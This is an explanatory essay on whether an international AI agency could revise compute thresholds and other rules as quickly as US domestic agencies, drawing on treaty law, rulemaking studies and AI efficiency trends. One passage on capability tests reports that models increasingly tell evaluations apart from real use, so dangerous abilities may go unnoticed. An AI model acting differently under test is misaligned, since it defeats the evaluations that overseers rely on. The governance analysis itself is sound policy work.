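# Can an international AI agency update its rules the way domestic agencies do?

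## What would an international AI agency do, and why does its speed matter?

A regulatory agency is a public body that writes and enforces the detailed rules for one field, such as aviation, medicines or nuclear power. The legislature delegates this power through a law that sets the agency's aims and the limits of its authority. Under the US Clean Air Act, for instance, Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to limit common air pollutants enough to protect public health, and the agency sets the figures. If the science changes, the agency can change a figure without a new law from Congress.

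Researchers have proposed similar international bodies for artificial intelligence, mainly because AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks even inside a state's own territory. An international body could revise its rules as readily as a domestic agency only if states gave it that power, normally through a treaty, because there is no world legislature to delegate it.

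### How a treaty binds states

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. After negotiators settle the text, governments sign it to show that they intend to join, but signing does not yet commit them to the treaty's main duties. A state takes on those duties when it ratifies the treaty, or formally consents to it. Many constitutions allow ratification only after a vote in parliament, and in the United States two-thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty enters into force, becoming binding only on the states that have ratified it, once it meets a condition set in its text, usually a minimum number of ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, needed 65 ratifications, and entered into force in April 1997.

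To amend a treaty, the parties normally have to agree on new wording and then each ratify it, as they did for the original. Those that do not ratify usually stay under the old text. Drafters therefore often put the general duties, institutions and voting rules in the main text, and put lists, limits and measuring methods in a technical annex. The annex binds the parties just as the main text does, but they can often change it more easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has its ban in the main text and its list of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection in an annex.

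A treaty also binds governments rather than companies, so an AI developer has to obey an international limit only after its own government has made it national law or a licence condition.

Some international institutions are not based on a treaty. The literature review *International AI Institutions* distinguishes formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, from treaty secretariats with a narrower mandate and from informal groups such as the G7. An informal group can agree on a statement quickly, but it cannot legally hold a member to that statement if the member later changes its mind.

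### Five tasks, and which of them go out of date

Proposals for an AI agency differ widely in the work they would give it. The same review sorted 49 of them into seven models, and Ho and colleagues listed eight functions. Some of these, such as joint research or shared access to advanced models, involve no regulation. The regulatory work consists of collecting evidence, setting rules, approving projects, inspecting, and punishing breaches.

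Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly, but experts can revise a scientific report without any parliament's approval because nobody has to obey it. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments and aims to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". One proposal in the review would have an AI panel publish structural assessments every three years and quick reports on special issues in between.

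Setting rules is the difficult function, because rules go out of date and revising them requires legal force. Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties or bans apply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with a threshold above which developers would face rigorous oversight, including audits of their models, information security and governance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter limits, with a coalition led by the United States and China using FLOP thresholds to restrict the scale of training itself. Ho and colleagues proposed a standard-setting organisation but warned that the pace of AI progress would make it difficult to keep its standards up to date.

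The agency would approve projects case by case, deciding, for example, whether a company may start a training run above the threshold. It has to decide quickly because an idle data centre is expensive, but each decision applies existing criteria. If those criteria are out of date, the approvals will be wrong however quickly they come, so here too the agency needs to keep its rules up to date.

An agency's right to enter data centres or demand records of chips could stay the same for decades, but its inspection methods would have to change sooner. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) needs so much of it. If a new technique allowed such models to be built with far less hardware, this approach would be less effective and inspectors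 would need new tools. Most changes of this kind belong in a technical manual.

Penalties need the least revision because a sanction for hiding a training run works the same way whatever the model can do. States may not be willing to impose sanctions on one another, but no procedure for updating the rules solves that problem.

### The update lag

The update lag is the time between a change in the technology and the day a revised rule binds those it covers. Suppose a treaty bans training any model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because the parties judged models above that size too dangerous. A laboratory then finds a method that produces the same abilities with a tenth of the computation. Until a revised rule takes effect, the laboratory can legally train a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that is as capable as one the treaty bans.

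To restore the protection they agreed on, the parties would have to cut the limit to 10<sup>25</sup>. In general, if a method makes training *k* times as efficient, a limit of *T* has to fall to *T*/*k*, and until it does, the ban doesn't cover training runs between those two figures. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If all of that fall came from better methods, an unchanged limit would be about three times too high after one year and a hundred times too high after four.

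The lag has four parts.

Someone outside the laboratory has to learn of the method and confirm what it does. The company may have kept it secret, and public bodies would struggle to discover it themselves. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) points out that too few institutions can test frontier AI independently, so governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate them.

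After experts propose a new limit, the agency or the parties decide whether to adopt it. A state whose companies are planning training runs that fall between the new limit and the old one has an obvious reason to object. How much its objection delays the change depends on the voting rule, because a single state can hold up a decision made by consensus but not one made by majority vote.

International bodies differ most from domestic ones in how their decisions become binding. A domestic agency's final rule normally takes effect on a date the agency chooses, unless a court or the legislature steps in. A new limit in a treaty's main text has to wait for countries to ratify it one by one, and in the meantime some states may be bound by the new limit and others by the old one. The wait can be much shorter if the limit is in an annex and the treaty provides an easier procedure for changing annexes.

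To comply with a new limit, governments write it into national rules, usually with a grace period. Companies redesign or cancel training runs, and inspectors adjust their checks. Someone also has to decide what happens to models that companies trained lawfully under the old limit, which may already be in use.

These times add up when one stage has to wait for another. An agency that can decide in a week but then needs four years of ratifications has a lag of more than four years, and better experts or faster meetings will hardly shorten it.

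The problem is harder if the new method doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, but gets its results from heavier computation when the model is running or from the software around the model. Lowering the treaty's training limit would not reliably catch this, because the limit measures the wrong thing. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), the abilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from this surrounding software and the computing power used to run them, not only from the underlying model. The paper considers letting a regulator update the criteria that trigger regulation, but warns that this may also prove difficult. In a treaty, how easily the criteria can be updated depends heavily on the drafting. If the annex contains only the number, and the main text specifies that it refers to training computation, the easy procedure can change only the number.

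### Where things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international body can set binding limits on frontier AI worldwide. The European Union makes binding AI law, but only for its member states and market. Other international arrangements help with noticing and discussing problems.

The United Nations has two institutions that work on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can turn its findings into limits that companies must obey. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from and the Dialogue gives every country a voice. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN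 News Service report in allAfrica, records Guterres's statement that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. On 22 November the Panel released a brief that recommends, among other things, that countries test AI systems in their own languages, since models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them.

At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway jointly published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The first signers included Germany,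 Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China. Komaitis put the total at more than 30 countries by October. Convening states would not give the institution power to decide for them, and the appeal leaves open whether the standards would bind anyone.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as first-day signatories. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November, Macron was speaking of 18 heads of state and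 government and 11 AI leaders.

The signers promise common methods for evaluating frontier models, shared reporting of serious incidents, and ways for developers to shut down their models. They want standards and tools to keep pace with advances in the models, but they set up no procedure for revising those standards and tools. Developers are to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they promise to meet only the safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

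The declaration's wording differs slightly between versions. The Canadian version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent priorities, while Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification. A declaration can gain signatories and change its wording this quickly because nobody has to ratify it, but for the same reason it cannot force anyone to stop a training run.

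At the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. The framework he described would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and support for countries that lack the means to apply them. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report published by The Express Tribune, says international regulation of AI looks like "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. American technology executives agreed to a voluntary code of conduct at a meeting with President Donald Trump in September, and China has promoted a separate World AI Cooperation Organization.

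Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the work will fall to a successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen when he spoke. His timetable is fast by diplomatic standards, but it is for a framework based on principles. If states met the November 2027 deadline and then wanted a legally binding limit, they would still have to write, sign and ratify a treaty.

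## How do domestic agencies keep their rules up to date?

A domestic agency can change a limit without ratification because the legislature agreed to such changes in advance, when it passed the law giving the agency its powers. Some of the conditions on that consent slow the agency down.

### Why legislatures delegate

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 told industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to work out what counted as best. If Congress had listed the technologies itself, its members would have had to learn about smokestack filters and amend the law whenever a better filter came on the market. Legislators also delegate to avoid blame. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) gives the example of airline safety. Politicians get little credit when planes land safely and a great deal of criticism after a crash, so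 they are glad to leave the subject to an agency.

The political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it from a supplier. If Congress makes the policy itself, its members have to gather the information, get a bill through two chambers and win votes with favours for particular districts. If it delegates, officials may pursue their own aims, such as a bigger budget or wider authority. Epstein and O'Halloran predict that legislators will delegate when making the policy themselves would do them more political harm than giving up control. That harm is mainly to their chances of re-election, so the arrangement Congress chooses need not produce the best policy.

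Congress writes the details of tax law itself, even though tax is as technical as aviation, because legislators gain a lot from granting tax breaks to particular industries. Of 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, only three delegated substantive authority to the executive. Epstein and O'Halloran also examined 257 important post-war laws and found that Congress delegated less, and attached more constraints to the authority it did delegate, when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency.

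Their account of military base closures shows how carefully legislators can design the terms. No member wanted to lose a base at home. In 1976 Congress required a full environmental study before any closure, and closures then stopped for about twelve years. In 1988 Congress gave the choice to a twelve-member commission. The defence secretary had 15 days to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole, and Congress then had 45 working days to pass a resolution against it, which the president could veto. The default outcome, meaning what happens if the deciding body fails to agree, was that the list took effect, so legislators did not have to agree on which bases to close, which they could never have done. The commission named 86 bases for closure, and the House overwhelmingly defeated a motion to stop the closures.

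### How they keep control

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can delegate to agencies. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that Congress also has to be extremely explicit if it wants the agency to decide a "major question" of great importance. Congress can make a mandate much narrower than the Constitution requires, which makes the agency easier to control but leaves it less room to revise its rules. For example, when Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 per cent in 1973, officials could only apply that figure.

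Politicians also control agencies through procedures. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast (the "McNollgast" of Asimow's *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*) argued that requiring an agency to announce a rule before adopting it forces it to move slowly and in public. On this view, some of the delay is deliberate, because it gives politicians time to hear from their constituents and step in.

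Courts check the agency's reasoning. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) traces "hard look" review to the early 1970s, when judges began to ask whether an agency had explained its decision in detail, considered alternatives and justified any departure from its earlier policy. If it hasn't, the court can cancel the rule or send it back to the agency. Revising a rule always departs from earlier policy, so the agency must justify every revision.

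Congress can also refuse to fund work on a rule or repeal the rule, and it has done both to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Several times in the 1990s, it barred OSHA from spending money on a rule to prevent repetitive-strain injuries. OSHA finally issued the rule in November 2000, and Congress repealed it four months later under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets simple majorities in both chambers strike down a recent rule if the president agrees. Once a rule is struck down this way, the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

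None of this amounts to close supervision. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that legislators who lacked the time and expertise to write a policy will also lack them when overseeing the agency. The obstacles to passing a law also protect the agency's decisions, since Congress normally needs a law to reverse them.

### Notice and comment, step by step

Most important US rules go through "notice and comment", a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides rulemaking into three phases.

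The process starts with a new law, a petition from industry or a problem raised by the agency's own staff. Officials collect information, outline the options and ask senior managers to approve a rulemaking. This phase has no fixed length, and staff may have worked on the subject for years before anybody counts it as a rulemaking.

The agency then drafts the rule, with a preamble that gives its reasons. Its economists, lawyers and technical staff estimate the rule's costs and benefits, the paperwork it would require and its effect on small businesses. If the rule is significant, for instance because it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the agency sends the draft to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which generally has 90 days to review it. Of the 12 rules in GAO's study that went through this review, ten changed as a result, five of them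 in the text of the regulation. One change required makers of dietary supplements to keep reserve samples for two years instead of three.

Next, the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites anyone to comment, often for 30 to 60 days. It has to consider the comments and either change the rule or explain why it hasn't. A significant rule goes back to the White House office for another review. The agency then publishes the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days for a major rule. Opponents can challenge the rule in court, but Congress never has to vote for it.

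### Faster routes

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) notes that agencies can skip the proposal stage in certain circumstances. The best-known exception is for "good cause", when asking for comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency can then issue an interim rule and take comments afterwards. In July 2010 three departments used an interim rule to make health plans cover preventive care under the new Affordable Care Act. They relied partly on good cause and partly on a special power in earlier health laws. According to the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, the departments issued the rule before it appeared in the government's published agenda of planned rules. But interim rules of this kind have no expiry date, and the departments did not finish replacing this one until July 2015.

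An aviation regulator can act within a day. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The directive grounded about 171 planes until operators had inspected them. A fast order can still be inadequate. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA took nine days to order a change to the flight manual. It did not order a change to the flight-control software that had pushed the plane's nose down, and a second MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

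Drug control has a problem much like the one with compute thresholds. A chemist who slightly alters a banned molecule may get a drug that has the same effect but is not on the banned list. US law therefore lets the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ban a drug temporarily if it poses an imminent hazard to public safety. The DEA gives 30 days' notice, and the ban lapses after two years, or three if the agency is already working on a permanent one. In February 2018 the DEA used this power against a whole family of chemicals related to fentanyl. It defined them by their structure, so the ban also covered variants that nobody had made yet. The ban was still temporary when the two years ran out. The deadline forced Congress to act, but Congress spent more than five years repeatedly extending the ban before making it permanent in July 2025. Of all these tools, the DEA's temporary ban is the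 closest to a true emergency rule, one that lapses after a fixed period unless somebody confirms it.

Agencies can often issue guidance more quickly than a rule because guidance creates no new legal duty. In guidance published in June 2020, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told developers of COVID-19 vaccines that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50 per cent effective in a placebo-controlled trial. A formal rule would probably have taken longer to write than the vaccines took to develop. The figure was not legally binding, but companies had reason to meet it because they needed the FDA's permission to sell a vaccine.

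Case-by-case licensing lets an agency deal with a new technology before writing rules for it. In December 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the construction of Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt, although the commission had developed much of its rulebook around water-cooled reactors. Its staff applied the general safety requirements to this one design and attached conditions to the permit. Licensing this way spares the agency from changing its rules, but each applicant may still have a long wait. The Hermes review took about two years.

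### Planned adaptation

Emergency powers help only once somebody has noticed a problem. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) surveyed US environmental, health and safety regulation for programmes that commit the agency from the start to revising its rules as knowledge improves, and that arrange to collect that knowledge. It found that such programmes are rare and identified five, including those for air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and sends its recommendations to the FAA, which decides whether to change the rules.

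Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener distinguish between discretionary and automatic adaptive regulation. In the discretionary version, officials review the evidence on a set date and decide what to change. In the automatic version, the rule contains a formula that adjusts the limit when some measured quantity changes. A formula saves the agency from making a new decision each time, but it only works if it tracks the right quantity, and the agency still needs another way to change the formula itself.

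Agencies can also adapt licences. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016), a conference talk, contrasts "adaptive licensing" with traditional drug licensing, in which many patients take a new drug after approval without anyone recording the results. In adaptive licensing, the regulator approves a drug earlier but conditionally, and only for patients for whom the benefits justify the risks. It then follows those patients through registries and electronic health records, and changes the label and the licence as evidence comes in.

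A scheduled review doesn't guarantee a revised rule. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its national air-quality limits every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. But the EPA didn't change its 1978 limit for lead until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90%. It did so only after an environmental group in Missouri sued to enforce the timetable.

### How fast are agencies in practice?

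Since the early 1990s, many US legal scholars have argued that rulemaking has "ossified" because courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies can no longer issue the rules they should in a reasonable time. GAO's 2009 case studies give some support to this. GAO randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules, four each from the Department of Transportation, the EPA, the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets, and found that they took about four years on average from start to final publication. The average was just over one year at the SEC, just over three at Transportation, five and a half at the EPA and seven at the FDA. An FDA rule on drug labelling information for doctors took nearly 14 years. GAO warned that its sample was not representative, and the agencies estimated the starting dates themselves.

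Yackee and Yackee reached a different conclusion from a much larger sample. They matched all 2,792 rules that agencies in the US Department of the Interior proposed for comment between 1950 and 1990 with the final rules that followed, and compared the period before 1976 with the years after it, when rulemaking had supposedly ossified.

| Interior Department proposals | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
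| Became final within about 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Became final within one year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Became final at all | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |

Rules clearly took longer in the later period. Yackee and Yackee still thought the evidence for ossification was weak, because agencies finished about 90 per cent of the rules within two years, issued large numbers of them by historical standards and abandoned hardly any more proposals than before. An earlier study of theirs covered 14,495 rules from across the federal government. Cary Coglianese reports in his review of that study, *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), that most of these rules took well under two years. He also reports that rules reviewed by the White House tended to be finished faster, except among the few already stuck for other reasons. This may be because agencies pay more attention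 to the rules they have to send for review.

The law professor Richard Pierce disagreed in his reply, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center. He called ossification a serious problem by "any plausible normative baseline" and cited research by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, who had observed that, to survive in court, a rule must be "essentially in final form" when the agency proposes it. If that is right, much of the work comes before the proposal, and Yackee and Yackee missed it because they measured time from the proposal. They acknowledge this weakness, and GAO's figures suggest that it is a large one, at least at the EPA, whose four rules spent an average of four years in preparation and only about a year and a half between proposal and final rule.

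The choice of department matters too. Yackee and Yackee picked Interior partly because its main agencies existed throughout the period. That criterion ruled out the EPA and OSHA, both created in 1970. Within Interior, the rules that most resemble AI limits are decisions to protect endangered species, which can be politically charged and depend on complicated science. These took longer than other rules. After 1973, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished slightly less than 60 per cent of them within a year of proposing them, compared with virtually all of its other rules.

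Later figures show the same spread. The Cato Institute examined 361 rules from 2005 to 2014, each with an economic effect of $100 million or more. Half were final within 401 days of first appearing on the government's agenda, but 40 took more than five years, and OSHA's four rules averaged a decade. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, put OSHA's average for such rules at 12.5 years, and OSHA's limit on silica dust took more than 19. Both groups found OSHA slow, although the Cato Institute wants more restraints on regulators and Public Citizen wants faster protection for workers.

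How quickly an agency can make a rule depends a lot on whether the government wants it. Between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, the Obama administration completed 61 major rules under its new financial and healthcare laws, using the same procedures that had supposedly become slow and rigid. Officials also told GAO that rules with a legal deadline or the backing of senior managers may move faster. A domestic agency can therefore revise a rule within a year or so if its leaders give it priority and few people resist. Revising a contested technical limit is more likely to take several years, and in that time a compute threshold could become far too high.

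### What the Supreme Court has changed

Three recent decisions affect how much US agencies can do under existing laws. In one of them, *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. As Caputo summarises it, the Court did so because the practice gave agencies too much autonomy with too little oversight. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. An agency could sometimes cover a new technology by reinterpreting an old law, but now, if a court decides that the law doesn't reach that far, the agency has to ask Congress for a new one. Congress can still delegate a choice explicitly, for example by telling an agency to set an "appropriate" limit. The courts then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, but they don't choose the limit.

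In *Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of a telecommunications subsidy asked the Supreme Court to limit Congress's power to delegate. The Federal Communications Commission funds the subsidy with a charge on telecommunications companies and resets the rate every quarter, using figures from a private company. The opponents argued that Congress had given away its power to tax without capping the amount. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, holding that the law gave the commission enough guidance and that the private company only advised it. Congress can therefore still let an agency reset a rate every quarter without a congressional vote on each change.

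The most recent decision concerns who controls the agencies. Congress had barred presidents from dismissing members of many regulatory commissions except for reasons such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court made an exception for the governors of the Federal Reserve in a separate case that day. Little changes for the EPA, since presidents could already dismiss its head.

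A president can now replace commissioners who resist a revision, which may speed up some changes, but the next president can use the same power to reverse them. The ruling also alters the bargain that Epstein and O'Halloran described, because independence helped make delegation acceptable to legislators. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, and the three dissenters all suggested that Congress might never have given the commissions such broad powers if it had expected the president to control them. Congress could now require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts, though the Congressional Research Service warns that this might make it harder for a commission to act quickly, or at all. Taking the powers back would be harder. Gorsuch expected a president to veto such a bill, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to recover powers it had delegated by ordinary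 majorities.

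## How fast do AI rules go out of date, and have regulators kept up?

AI changes a lot in two years, so waiting that long for a revised rule can do more harm than it would for a technology that barely changes in that time. Researchers track the pace of AI mainly by measuring the computation used in training, the computation needed to reach a given ability, and the length of the tasks that models can complete.

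### How fast the technology is moving

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Companies often keep these figures secret, so there may have been larger runs. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has also risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023.

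Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. It improves when better methods or data let a developer get the same result with less computation, and researchers have to infer the rate by comparing models. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites three estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about four. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that it was three.

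These figures agree less closely than they seem to, because they don't all measure the same thing. *The Price of Progress* measured the price of running models, not training them. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year, and got its factor of three by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Still, a factor of about three fits the wider literature. Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts software progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, at "several times per year".

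*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a far higher estimate. It tracked the least computation any model had needed to reach each level of a capability index, and found that this minimum fell by a factor of about 60 a year, or halved every two months. The figure depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels, so it is best treated as a high-end estimate. It also measures how fast developers catch up with an ability that already exists, which is easier than reaching it first. But a regulator faces this kind of catching up when it tries to keep a known ability out of reach.

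METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the number of hours a human expert would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR published its next major update on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models still did worse than people at open-ended work that depends on judgement.

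The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would move the date when models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

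Capability tests go out of date too. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published results from a set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A regulator that replaced its compute threshold with a capability test would have to keep revising the test.

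### What a fixed limit allows after a delay

The efficiency figures can be used to estimate the effect of a delay. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, then after *L* years a model trained exactly at a fixed threshold matches one that would have needed *a<sup>L</sup>* times the threshold when the rule was made. The table shows this drift for *a* = 3 (the central estimate), 4 (Amodei's guess) and 60 (the upper case).

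| Yearly efficiency gain (*a*) | 30 days | Six months | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 60 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 60 | 3,600 | about 780 million |

If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, an agency that could revise its limit in 30 days would lose almost nothing. If the revision took four years, the average for the US rules that GAO studied, models at the limit would match ones that had needed 81 times as much computation at the start. At a factor of 60 a year, even six months would be too long. The five-year figure in that row simply extrapolates the annual rate, and there is no reason to think such a rate could last.

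The calculation assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate, that developers near the limit use the best methods, and that the threshold counts all the computation that matters. It also assumes that large and small models gain equally, which is doubtful. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed key innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and including others from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold at small scale. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. A low threshold may therefore go out of date more slowly than the table suggests.

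A fixed threshold can also become too strict. If training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold set at the size of the largest run will be a fifth of the size of the largest run a year later, and a twenty-fifth after two years. By then it covers many models well behind the frontier. A legislature that wants to regulate only the most advanced models therefore has to keep raising the threshold, while one that wants to control a particular dangerous ability has to keep lowering it. An agency can't update the threshold sensibly until someone has decided which of these goals the rule serves.

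### Why changing the number may not be enough

Both corrections assume that training compute remains a good guide to what a model can do, but it is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. Developers refine a model for particular tasks, or let it work through intermediate steps before it answers, using computing power that a training threshold doesn't count.

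For example, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator that ranked models by training compute would have treated GPT-5 as the lesser concern. Training compute still carries some information about a model's capability, however. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop, and Bengio and colleagues note that more computation in the initial training still improves models.

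Developers can also get around a threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model picks up much of the stronger model's ability, but its training compute can be far below the threshold unless the rule also counts the compute used to train the stronger model. Reuel and Undheim (2024) warned in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that developers might also split their work into several models, each trained to just under the threshold.

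Regulators would struggle to detect a company that stayed below a threshold by distillation, fine-tuning or spreading its training across several providers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that companies report themselves. None of them has an independent technical means of checking those figures or detecting these tactics.

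Governments still use compute thresholds because the alternatives are worse in other ways. Ansari gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that inspectors can find, states can restrict access to the chips, and computation comes in units that anyone can count. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute works better as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely than as a measure of danger.

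### Broad principles or specific rules

Legislators can avoid some of this updating by putting less detail into the law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a 70 mph speed limit with a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed". The speed limit is a rule, so drivers know in advance what it allows and a camera can check whether they obey. The duty is a principle, so drivers have to work out what it requires and the authorities judge each case. For AI, a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities with a named protocol, while a principle might require only that their systems be "safe and secure".

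Principles need updating less often than rules, and legislators can write them before anyone knows which safety measures work. They also let companies try new measures. But they cost more to enforce, give companies less certainty and leave much of the interpretation to firms whose interests differ from the public's. With rules, companies may meet the wording without serving the purpose, or exploit loopholes. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests but not on the road.

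They argue that policymakers should decide separately how specific to make each requirement. A requirement can be specific if people understand the risk well and know which behaviour reduces it. The case for a specific rule is also stronger if companies badly need certainty or have incentives that conflict with the public interest. If neither the risk nor the remedy is clear, a specific rule may make companies do the wrong thing.

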